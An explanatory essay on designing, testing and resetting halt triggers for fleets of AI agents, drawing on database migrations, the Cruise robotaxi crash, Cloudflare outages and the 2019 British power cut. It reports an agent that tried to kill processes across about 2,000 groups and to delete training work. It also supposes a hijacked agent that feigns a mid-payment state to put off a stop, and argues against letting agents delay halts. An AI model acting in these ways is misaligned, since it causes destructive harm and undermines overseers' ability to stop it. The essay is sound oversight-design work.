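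Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when all the agents face the same danger, such as a faulty update to their model. It can also be the most harmful response, so the power to do it needs protection. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

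### Stopping halfway through a database migration

The harm from a halt also depends on when it comes. Anthropic's log includes cases where agents tried to migrate a live database, which means changing how it stores its data. Claude Code's auto mode now blocks such migrations by default. Blocking a migration before it starts leaves the database unchanged, but halting it partway through may not.

An AI agent might move 100,000 customer addresses from an old table to a new one by copying them, switching the website's ten servers to the new table one at a time, and then deleting the old table.

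| When the agent stops | Condition of the website | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| During the copying | Works normally from the old table | Finish or discard the copy |
| After switching four of the ten servers | Customers' changes go to two different tables | Merge the two tables |
| After switching all ten servers | Works normally from the new table | Delete the old table when convenient |
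| After deleting the old table | Works normally | Nothing, unless the new table turns out to be faulty |

If customers change 500 addresses an hour, a two-hour halt after the fourth server puts about 400 changes in the new table and 600 in the old one. Some customers will see their old address again, depending on which server answers them. The same halt a few minutes earlier or later would cause almost no trouble.

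Withdrawing the agent's credentials at that moment would be worse than a pause, because the agent could neither finish the switch nor reverse it. Rolling back all ten servers to the old table would lose the 400 changes unless someone copied them across first.

### Staged writes and safe stopping points

A staged write keeps a halt from leaving a job's changes partly applied. The agent prepares its changes where nobody else uses them, and software then applies them in one step that takes effect completely or not at all. In the migration, all ten servers could look up the name of the current table in one shared setting. The agent would fill and check the new table, and a single change to that setting would then switch every server, so a halt could not leave some servers on the old table and others on the new one.

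Databases use a log to recover after an interruption. Before changing the stored data, the database records each intended change in the log, then adds a final entry called a commit. If the power fails, the database reads the log when it restarts, completes the changes that have a commit entry, and discards the rest.

The software has to check for other people's changes before it commits. If someone has updated a customer's address since the agent copied it, the new table is out of date, and the software must copy that record again before switching to the new table.

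A change that spans two separate databases needs a further procedure called two-phase commit. A coordinating program sends each database its part of the change. Each database saves its part, locks the affected records and reports that it is ready, after which it must follow the coordinator's decision. If both are ready, the coordinator instructs them to commit. If the coordinator stops after both report ready but before it sends a decision, both databases have to keep their records locked until it returns. The coordinator should therefore be separate from the agent, so that a trigger can halt the agent without halting the coordinator.

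Emails can wait in a queue until the rest of the work has succeeded. But many outside services do not offer two-phase commit. For steps that use these services, the designer can mark safe stopping points, where the agent can stop without leaving anything half done. The software checks for a stop request at each point. If a payment has already left one account, the software finishes or reverses the transfer before it stops the agent.

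The wait for a stop is at most the longest gap between two points where the agent can stop. Copying 100,000 addresses in one batch might take 200 seconds. In batches of 1,000, each batch would take about two seconds, and a stop would take effect within that time. The software also needs a fixed deadline after which it stops the agent wherever it is, in case a step hangs.

### Cruise's automatic pull-over

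A default stopping action can cause harm if it is based on a wrong assessment of the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet.

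Cruise had designed the car to choose between staying still and pulling out of traffic after a collision. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the choice depended partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact protects the passengers and keeps the road clear, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

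Such a manoeuvre aims to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term overstates how safe this is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A different safeguard limited the harm to the woman. Her body made a wheel slip, and the car halted after its software detected that it was not moving properly. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

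Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds. According to the investigation that Cruise (2024) released, one of them saw that it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision, even if the car blocks the road. A short wait would have delayed other drivers only slightly, and it might have prevented the woman from being dragged. If nobody answers, the car should stay still unless it has good evidence that moving is safer, such as when it is on fire with passengers inside.

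Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. NHTSA (2023) warns in the recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

AI agents can have a similar default. A company might tell its coding agents to publish their unfinished work before they stop, so that nothing gets lost. If an agent is being stopped because it copied a password into a file, publishing its work would also publish the password. A designer should list the assumptions behind each default stopping action, then test what happens when each one is false.

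### What laws and company rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that selects job applicants, can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, but a button that stopped the migration with four servers switched would probably not meet the requirement, even if it worked instantly.

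California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely and promptly. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill did not specify how to weigh that disruption against the danger from the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it applied to models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of their use.

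Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models puts human control before finishing a task. A model must therefore accept a shutdown, and must let a task fail if it cannot finish within the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A model that obeyed it perfectly could leave a migration half done, so agents still need safe stopping points.

### Whether an agent should be free to delay a stop

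The harm from badly timed halts suggests an argument for giving agents some control over them:

- False trips do harm.
- The agent often knows what a stop would cost at that moment.
- Therefore, the agent should be free to delay a stop.

False trips can do harm, but how much depends on how the system responds. A false block in Claude Code leads to one retry, while a false halt in the middle of a transfer can leave $500 missing. This is as much a reason to choose milder responses and better stopping points as it is to allow delays.

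An agent may also have information that a monitor lacks, such as the fact that it has debited one account and still has to credit another. The monitor may see only the latest command. But agents often fail to use the information they have. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence of the agent's mistake was present before the run failed, and agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. Agents probably make better use of evidence in runs that succeed, but a halt matters most when a run is going wrong.

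Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The agent may know what a stop would cost, but the decision also depends on what a delay could cost. If s is the share of trips with a real danger, h the harm a short delay avoids after a false trip, and D the extra damage during the delay after a correct one, the delay is worthwhile when:

(1 − s)·h > s·D

If 2 per cent of trips are correct and stopping the agent immediately loses $500 when a trip is false, the expected loss from false trips is $490 per trip. A delay that avoids this loss is worthwhile if a dangerous agent could do less than $24,500 of extra damage during the delay, since 2 per cent of $24,500 is $490. So when false trips are common and the possible damage is small, a short delay can be the better choice.

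That calculation assumes a fixed delay. If the agent chooses the length, a dangerous agent can choose a long one, and D may become very large. For example, an agent hijacked by hidden instructions could claim to be in the middle of a payment every time it is told to stop. A suspect agent can't be relied on to decide how long it needs, because whatever made it dangerous may also affect what it reports.

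Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier for this reason. When its engineers included those explanations and the agent's tool results, the classifier did worse on the test of real overeager actions. The engineers think the agent's account may have influenced the classifier, though the shorter record may also have helped because it is easier to read. An agent can be wrong about events without having bad intentions. The Cruise car, for example, moved because its software had misjudged the crash.

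Safe stopping points provide most of the benefit of a delay without letting the agent choose when to stop. For example, the designer decides beforehand that a transfer may finish, and the software that carries it out tracks whether the credit still has to be made. The agent cannot get more time by giving a better reason.

An agent can provide information about the effects of stopping without deciding whether to stop. The best remaining argument for letting it decide is that designers cannot foresee every situation. For example, an agent may notice during an unusual repair that stopping now would leave a valve open. It should be able to report this, and the software could check the valve's sensor before allowing the agent a few more seconds. If a process needs constant control, a separate, simple controller should take over when the agent stops.

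### A person's authority to stop an agent

Operators can use the rate of false trips to set an automatic trigger's limit, but they should not use it to restrict a person's authority to stop an agent. If 98 per cent of a trigger's trips are false, raising its limit may be sensible. Making the stop button harder to use would not reduce those false trips, and would weaken protection against dangers the trigger misses. A person may also want to stop an agent for a reason that no signal measures, such as a phone call from a worried customer.

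Anthropic's test with paid testers does not weaken this case, because someone who has already decided to stop an agent is not trying to spot one dangerous request in a long series. The testers did badly at that task, which is a reason to let software handle routine approvals.

People can stop an agent at a bad moment too, so the stop button could let them choose between stopping at the next safe point and stopping immediately. The software could show any unfinished steps beside these options. The agent should not be able to refuse or postpone either choice.

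The same principle applies to smaller limits, such as a user telling Claude Code not to deploy anything before a review. The classifier treats this instruction as a block, which stays in place even if the agent judges that the review is complete. But the classifier reads the instruction from the conversation, so the block can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a firm guarantee to set the limit as a fixed rule in the settings.

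## Testing, resetting and reviewing triggers

A trigger with a sensible limit and a mild response can still fail the first time it fires, because it may run so rarely that its faults stay hidden until an emergency. This happened with the failsafe in Google's 2016 outage.

On 9 August 2019, emergency equipment in Scotland cut off about 23,000 customers because it was wrongly set to act when the power grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz instead of 48.5. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and power companies, reports only one comparable loss of generation in the previous 25 years. The mistake had therefore had very few chances to come to light.

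### Cloudflare's killswitch

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They increased the amount of each request that the filter could examine, and released this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off.

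Cloudflare's engineers used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a filtering rule that misbehaves. The company had used it in earlier incidents, and the engineers followed its written procedure. But the testing tool depended on an "execute" rule, which starts a second set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the killswitch to a rule of that kind. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but the next piece of code failed when it tried to read the second set's results, which did not exist.

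The command reached every server within seconds. From 8:47 a.m. UTC, the affected websites returned errors to almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. Staff reversed the change at 9:11, and service returned a minute later. The bug had been in the code for many years.

People operated this switch, but an automatic trigger that used it would have run into the same bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, because operators need ways to change a running system when it behaves unexpectedly. Cloudflare's earlier successes with the switch support this view. Testing the switch on one rule of each kind, on a single test server, would probably have exposed the bug.

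### Running a trigger in silence

In shadow mode, a new trigger receives real signals but can't act, and the operator logs each time it would have fired. This is safe, takes little effort, and quickly exposes false trips that have a common cause.

Wu (2026) tested a detector for made-up content in the output of a working system of AI agents in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. On its first silent run, the detector wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources as repeated filler text. It would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu fixed the detector that day, and it raised no alarms in the 26-day silent trial that followed.

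The next step was to switch the detector on, so that its alarms would lower quality scores and alert a person. Wu checked the switch first and found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting and would have stayed in silent mode indefinitely. After that repair, another fault appeared on the first live day. The software added alarms only after it had assembled the information for the scores, so the alarms could not affect them. Silent running is unlikely to find such faults because they are in the part of the system that it leaves switched off.

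The detector raised no alarms in 12 recorded live days. Wu had set the rules for judging the results beforehand, and so reported the share of correct alarms as undefined rather than perfect. Even the 38 quiet days together are weak evidence, because a detector that raises a false alarm on one day in 13, on average, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 38 days.

Testing a trigger on records of past work is faster. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also fired on 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. That result would give an operator good reason to change the monitors before letting them halt anything.

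But recordings and silent runs only show what happened when the agent carried on. To learn what a halt would leave half done, or whether a warning would help, the operator needs a live comparison, such as the 50-task pilot that Vasudev and colleagues used.

### Releasing a trigger in stages

After a silent trial, the operator can try the trigger on a few agents, and test every later change to its limits the same way. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this with filters that block requests outside an agent's job. New rules first run silently on a sample of real traffic, then block requests in a limited release, and then fully replace the old rules. The new rules stay the same throughout, and staff can restore the old ones if the new ones do worse. In use, the filters have a false-block rate below 1 per cent and a false-allow rate below 2 per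 cent.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends deciding before a trial what result will end it and who has the authority to do so. The paper is about changes agents make to themselves, but the advice suits triggers too, because people who have spent months building a trigger may be tempted to explain away a bad first week. Lonkar also suggests that silent running or human approval may be more suitable than live trials for agents that modify records.

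Small trials mostly find common faults. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours of an agent's work, a trial of ten agents working eight hours each has only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing it. A trial of that size also can't show what happens when 200 agents stop together.

Staged release also slows down urgent changes. Cloudflare accepts this delay in *Code Orange* (2025), a plan it published two weeks after the December outage. Configuration changes would go through the same stages as new software, starting with employees' own traffic, and the system would roll them back automatically if its health measurements got worse. Cloudflare decided that near-instant changes to the whole network are rarely necessary. An order to stop a dangerous agent is an exception that has to skip the stages, so the operator needs to test it beforehand.

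### Injected faults and rehearsed rollbacks

A trigger that doesn't fire during a trial may be well set or broken. An operator can find out which by causing the fault it is meant to catch. AWS recommends doing this every quarter, outside the live system, and warns that recovery mechanisms that work separately may fail when used together. The operator can also interfere with the trigger itself, for example by delaying its readings or shutting down its monitor.

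Wu also ran the opposite test, disabling the detection rule that was supposed to catch each of six past failures. All six then got through, which confirmed that the rules were responsible for catching them. This test was worthwhile because the same system had once run 67 checks for months even though they contained no commands and so tested nothing.

Fault injection tests only for problems somebody has thought of. Wu's rules caught all six known failures in the test but none of the four new kinds. Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe a similar gap in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. Cloudflare had written a program to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. A faulty query caused the program to select every customer's blocks and begin deleting them. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the program acting on its own.

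The program worked through its list gradually, so engineers could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Repairs took more than another four hours. Many customers could restore their addresses themselves, but about 300 blocks had also lost settings, which engineers had to resend to every server.

A rehearsal that starts with a complete failure would miss this difficulty, so staff should also practise restoring a partly damaged system, using their normal accounts and passwords. In both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025, security controls delayed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed. A rehearsal still can't show what real customers will have changed by the time of a rollback.

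After the February outage, Cloudflare planned an automatic trigger to stop changes that spread too fast or too widely. By May 2026, it had completed its wider programme to make configuration changes safer, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026).

### The trains that waited for technicians

The British power cut of August 2019 began when lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire at 4:52 p.m. A wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost at once, along with many small generators, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by the energy regulator Ofgem. The grid's frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and relays disconnected 1.15 million customers to balance supply and demand. The frequency returned to normal within five minutes, and all the customers had power again within 45.

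Some trains took much longer to recover, although their power supply had not failed. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains that 29 trains north of London shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49 hertz. At frequencies outside the normal range, their electrical equipment could interfere with the railway's signals. This risk ended when the frequency recovered, about half a minute later.

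The trains had two versions of the same software. With the older version, drivers could restart the train themselves, and seven did so after the control room worked out the problem and radioed instructions. With the newer version, a technician had to come to the train with a laptop. Twenty-two trains needed a technician, and only 18 technicians were available at first. An earlier report by ESO, which balanced supply and demand on the grid, gave a higher count of about 60 trains, half of which needed a technician. King's Cross and St Pancras stations closed for several hours, and train companies cancelled 371 services.

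Siemens, which built the trains, had good reason to make the reset stricter. A driver who wanted to get moving might restart a train without knowing that it had a damaged part, and restoring power to that part could start a fire. But Siemens also required a technician after a low-frequency fault, which affects every train with the same software, whereas a damaged part usually affects only one. Siemens later accepted that low frequency should not have required a technician.

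Under the original design, the equipment stopped below 49 hertz and restarted automatically above 49.5 hertz. The gap between the two thresholds (hysteresis) was there to prevent it from repeatedly switching on and off. Ofgem concluded that an automatic reset would have prevented the disruption to these trains.

### Resetting before anyone knows the cause

Some resets that evening may also have come too soon. Ofgem criticised ESO for letting the wind farm, Hornsea 1, return to service before its owner had finished investigating the failure. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes before the lightning strike, without causing a loss of power. Ofgem reports no harm from the early return, but another disturbance that night could have caused the same failure, because the owner didn't install a software correction until the next day.

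Two local networks also reconnected customers before ESO told them to, because of how their control systems were set up. If demand returns before enough generation is available, the frequency can fall again and cause more disconnections. This did not happen, but the two networks agreed to pay £1.5 million. Elsewhere, networks reconnected customers in steps, on ESO's instructions.

The choice depends on the cost of waiting and the harm from a second failure. Let w be the hourly cost of staying stopped, t the hours needed to find the cause, q the chance that the fault is still there, and H the harm if the system restarts with it. Waiting for a diagnosis is worthwhile when:

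q·H > w·t

If a halt costs $1,000 an hour and diagnosis takes two hours, waiting for the diagnosis costs $2,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault remains, waiting is worthwhile when a second failure would cost more than $20,000. For the trains, that chance was almost zero once the frequency had recovered, so waiting for technicians gained nothing.

An automatic reset therefore suits a cause that the system can measure and that leaves no damage, such as a low grid frequency. A delay before the reset helps when a signal may recover only briefly. A person should reset the system when there may be hidden damage, provided enough people are available for the worst day. Restarting in steps reduces H. If an operator first restarts ten of 200 agents, a remaining fault can do only about a twentieth as much harm in the same time as it could if all 200 restarted at once.

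Some systems can't restart quickly even when the cause of the shutdown is obvious. An oil refinery shut down safely during the same power cut but took several weeks to resume full operations, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee. Any estimate of the harm from a false trip has to include the time needed to restart.

### Reviewing each trip

Grid companies already report their relays' mistakes. After an AI agent's trigger trips, a reviewer should classify the trip as correct, false or undecidable. It helps to write down the criteria before looking at any results. Even a correct trip may have caused trouble, which the reviewer should record separately.

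How often a trigger trips is a poor measure of its accuracy. Pal and colleagues make the same point about block rates and about disagreements between new and old rules, since either set may be wrong. At Uber, a stronger model judges unlabelled requests without seeing the filter's decision. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

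A biased judge can be worse than none. Lonkar simulated a judge that overrated every proposed change to an agent by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change that lowered the agent's true score by 0.10 appeared to raise it by 0.15. The process accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. Correcting the judge against a more reliable reference reduced this number to zero, but the corrected process also rejected about a third of the good changes when it used the smallest sample, 5,000 cases per measurement.

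Undecidable trips need their own category because reviewers under pressure may otherwise count them as successes. Wu leaves them out when calculating the share of correct alarms, which is reasonable but can hide how uncertain the result is. Suppose 10 of 40 trips are correct, 20 are false and 10 are undecidable. Leaving out the undecidable trips gives 33 per cent, but the true figure could be from 25 to 50 per cent. An operator should report that range as well.

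The harm that a trigger prevents is hard to count because, after a successful halt, no one sees what would have happened without it. If a trigger stops an agent from deleting a folder, a reviewer may be able to tell that the folder was important, but not whether the agent would have noticed its mistake or whether a colleague had a copy. Replaying the task in a test environment can show what the agent would probably have done next, but not how customers would have reacted.

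When the danger is mild and reversible, an operator can get better evidence by letting a random share of flagged actions go ahead and comparing the results. This would be reckless for an agent that might empty a bank account.

Reviewers also have to check tasks that raised no alarm for cases where the trigger should have fired. If they check 300 of 10,000 such tasks at random and find no harm, up to about 1 per cent of the 10,000, or 100 tasks, could still be harmful.

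### A specification for 200 agents

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and an operator would need to substitute its own measurements. A company has 200 agents that copy changes of address from customers' requests into its records. Each agent makes 100 updates an hour, eight hours a day. A separate program compares every saved record with the customer's original request. About 1 per cent normally fail, mostly because of harmless spelling differences.

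| Part of the trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | Failed comparisons in an agent's last 50 updates |
| Warning at 4 failures | Staff see the failed records, and the agent keeps working |
| Stop at 6 failures | The agent finishes its current record and stops; its requests wait in the queue |
| Automatic reset | The agent handles the next 20 requests in a test copy; if none fails, it restarts with its count at zero, and otherwise a person decides |
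| Second trip within an hour | The agent stays stopped until a person resets it |
| Cap of 20 stopped agents | The software stops no more agents and turns off automatic resets; it holds every other agent's updates and alerts a person |
| Comparison program unavailable for two minutes | The software holds all updates until it returns |

The cap limits how many agents a faulty comparison program can stop. It doesn't apply to staff, who can stop any number of agents at any time. The hold prevents the agents still running from saving more errors. Customers can usually wait an hour for a change of address, but the same hold could be dangerous when agents handle medical emergencies.

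If failures are independent, normal work across all 200 agents will produce about 18 warnings a day and one false stop a week. The reset test is stricter than the trip limit. An agent with the normal 1 per cent failure rate passes the test about four times in five, while one that gets 10 per cent of records wrong passes about one time in eight.

The trial begins with four weeks of silent running, in which about four false stops would be normal. The trigger then goes live on ten agents for two weeks, and on 50 for another two. Ten agents would probably have no false stops in those first two weeks, so staff have to trip the trigger deliberately to test the stop and the reset. They also have to rehearse the cap in a test copy, since ten agents can't reach it.

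Suppose the comparison program has an outdated list of postcodes. At 10:00, one agent has correctly saved six addresses from a new housing estate, but all six fail the comparison and the agent stops. The next 20 requests are ordinary, so the agent passes the test and restarts at 10:12. By 10:40, six more customers from the estate have sent requests, and the agent stops again. This time a person has to review the stop. She finds that the addresses are right, adds the missing postcodes and restarts the agent at 11:10. Both trips are recorded as false. The agent has been stopped for a total of 42 minutes and about 70 updates are late, but no record is wrong.

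Suppose that at 2:00 p.m. the company's website team changes the layout of the request file. All the agents start saving delivery addresses as billing addresses, which is wrong for 40 per cent of customers. After about five minutes, 20 agents have stopped and the software holds the updates from the other 180. By then the agents have saved about 1,800 records, about 720 of them wrong.

A person finds the cause at 2:35 and corrects it by 3:00. She discards the held updates, then restarts ten agents and, half an hour later, the rest. More than 28,000 updates are late. Staff check that nobody has since changed the 720 records, correct them from the original requests, and redirect any parcels already on their way to a wrong address. If the cap had let the other 180 agents keep saving, they would have added about 3,600 errors in the half hour before she found the cause. Without any trigger, the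 agents would have made about 16,000 errors in two hours.

Staff at the company already check a few records every hour. Each quarter, the company puts a similar fault into a test copy and measures how soon the trigger and the hourly checks each find it. If the hourly checks find it as soon as the trigger does in three drills in a row, the company removes the trigger, because it would still trip falsely without adding protection.
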